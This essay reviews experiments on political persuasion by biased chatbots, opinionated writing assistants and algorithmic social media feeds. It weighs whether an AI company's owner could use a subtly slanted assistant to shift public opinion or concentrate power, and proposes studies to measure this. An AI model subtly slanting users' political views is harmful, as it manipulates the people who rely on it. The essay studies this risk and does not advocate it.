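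A slanted chatbot may sway users even when they notice the slant. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people talked to politically biased chatbots. Their opinions and how they chose to divide a budget moved toward the chatbot's side, even when it wasn't their own party's, and recognising the bias did little to prevent this.

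That seems to conflict with *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, in which warnings about ChatGPT's bias did make it less persuasive. The warnings told people that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the opposing party, and one version added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. People may discount a chatbot they see as working for the other side but tolerate one they see as merely biased. If so, critics of a slanted assistant would do better to show whose interests it serves than to point out its bias.

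Slant can also reach people who aren't looking for news. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side. The suggestions influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which studied how such suggestions change the way people develop ideas, points out that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to select which arguments and examples to offer. A company that makes email or word-processing software could therefore influence people who never read the news, though perhaps only on the subjects they write about.

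### Changing what people read and watch

A few researchers have randomly changed people's news sources in ordinary life. Before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave some households a free subscription to the Washington Post and others a free subscription to the more conservative Washington Times. People who received either paper became more likely to support the Democratic candidate, though their knowledge and stated opinions didn't measurably change. In that election, the news itself seems to have mattered more than the paper's slant.

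In 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week for a month, and used quizzes to check that they were watching. The viewers who switched became about 7 percentage points more likely to support voting by mail and about 13 points less likely to believe that activists would shoot many more police officers if Biden won. These are substantial changes for committed partisans shortly before an election, but most of the effects faded.

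The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang found more lasting effects in China. They gave about 1,800 university students in Beijing free software for getting past government censorship, and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did very little, because few students used it to read foreign news. But when the researchers also rewarded some students for learning what foreign outlets had reported, many kept reading after the rewards stopped and became more critical of the government. This suggests that outside news can counter a captured press, but only if someone first gives people a reason to seek it out.

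Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found much weaker effects on opinion. Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academic researchers change what consenting users saw for three months, with about 23,000 people in each Facebook experiment. One group saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by an algorithm, and they spent less time on the site and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. A second group saw no reshared posts and learned less about the news. The last group saw about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes or hostility between the parties.

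These results count against the idea that any change to a feed will move voters. But nobody was using the feeds to promote a candidate or a policy, as Kastner's CEO does, and a chronological feed isn't designed to do so. Meta also had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of the study, which may have made its normal algorithm look less harmful than it usually is.

An experiment on X, published in *Nature* in 2026, did find a change in opinion. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to either an algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who had to switch from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but didn't change their party loyalty. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in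 the other direction.

The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This resembles Tegmark's persuasion sequences, in which each video brings the viewer back for another. Researchers see the effects of a single conversation fade, but a feed's effects might last longer because a feed can change where people get their next piece of news.

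Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues also tested the effect of a feed's tone, using a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,200 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving hostile political posts down warmed users' feelings toward the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by a similar amount.

### Voluntary use and the 2026 elections

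Many voters already ask AI about politics without being paid to. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, at the British government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,499 people about the 2024 general election. They estimated that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before the vote to look for information relevant to their choice. In separate experiments, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did.

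So reaching a tenth of the public is plausible, at least just before an election. But asking a chatbot when the polls close is much shorter and less political than the 14-minute conversations in the persuasion study. Voters could also use a chatbot to check claims they saw elsewhere, and it could correct the false ones.

Campaigns can start conversations with voters rather than wait for them to ask. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with people. One of their sources is a case study that Convos published about Wisconsin's Supreme Court election. A text message reaches voters who would never click on an ad for a chatbot, though they can ignore it.

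A campaign could measure the effect by sending the messages to a random sample of the phone numbers on its list. American states keep public records of who voted, so researchers could compare turnout between people who got a message and people who didn't. The records don't show whom anyone voted for, so to learn that, the campaign would need to run a survey, or send the messages to whole voting districts chosen at random and compare their results with those of other districts.

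### The measurements that matter most

To judge whether a deliberate takeover could work, it would be most useful to measure how a mild slant affects people who use the same assistant for months. Research has only begun to approach this. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that one chatbot conversation briefly reduced polarization, but the effect was gone at a follow-up more than two weeks later. The study concludes that people may need repeated conversations for the change to last.

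*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* tested repetition with 318 people, who got answers from a simulated assistant that favoured one candidate. After one exposure, the number of people who would vote for that candidate was 72.1 percent higher than at the start. It was 91.2 percent higher after two exposures and 98.6 percent higher after three. If 50 people in 100 had supported the candidate at the start, 86 would do so after the first exposure and 99 after the third. Increases this large are hard to imagine in a real election, where voters also have friends, party loyalties and other news. Three exposures to a simulated assistant are also very different from six months of using a real one.

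A better test would give consenting volunteers one of two versions of an assistant for six months. The versions would lean slightly in opposite directions on an issue few people follow, such as AI liability. Researchers would measure opinions every month and again after removing the slant. If the gap between the groups kept growing, Tegmark's gradual persuasion would look much more realistic. If it stopped at a point or two, the assistant's owner would need more than gradual persuasion to win.

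The case for concentration without a plan depends more on what assistants replace. An hour with a chatbot might replace an hour of partisan television and leave someone better informed, or it might replace three newspapers that used to contradict each other. To find out, researchers could pay a random group of regular users to give up chatbots for six weeks, as another team did with Facebook in 2020, and record where they get their news instead.

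The sceptics' case depends mainly on how often people hear political arguments from AI when they aren't paid to listen. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues predict that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. They make an exception for governments that control AI development and could build their preferred narratives into AI systems.

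AI companies could test much of that prediction by publishing how many users discuss a political issue each month, how long they spend on it and how often they return. If the typical user did this once a year for two minutes, even a very persuasive assistant would have little effect on most issues. But sceptics could no longer base their case on people's lack of interest in politics if a tenth of the public did it every week.
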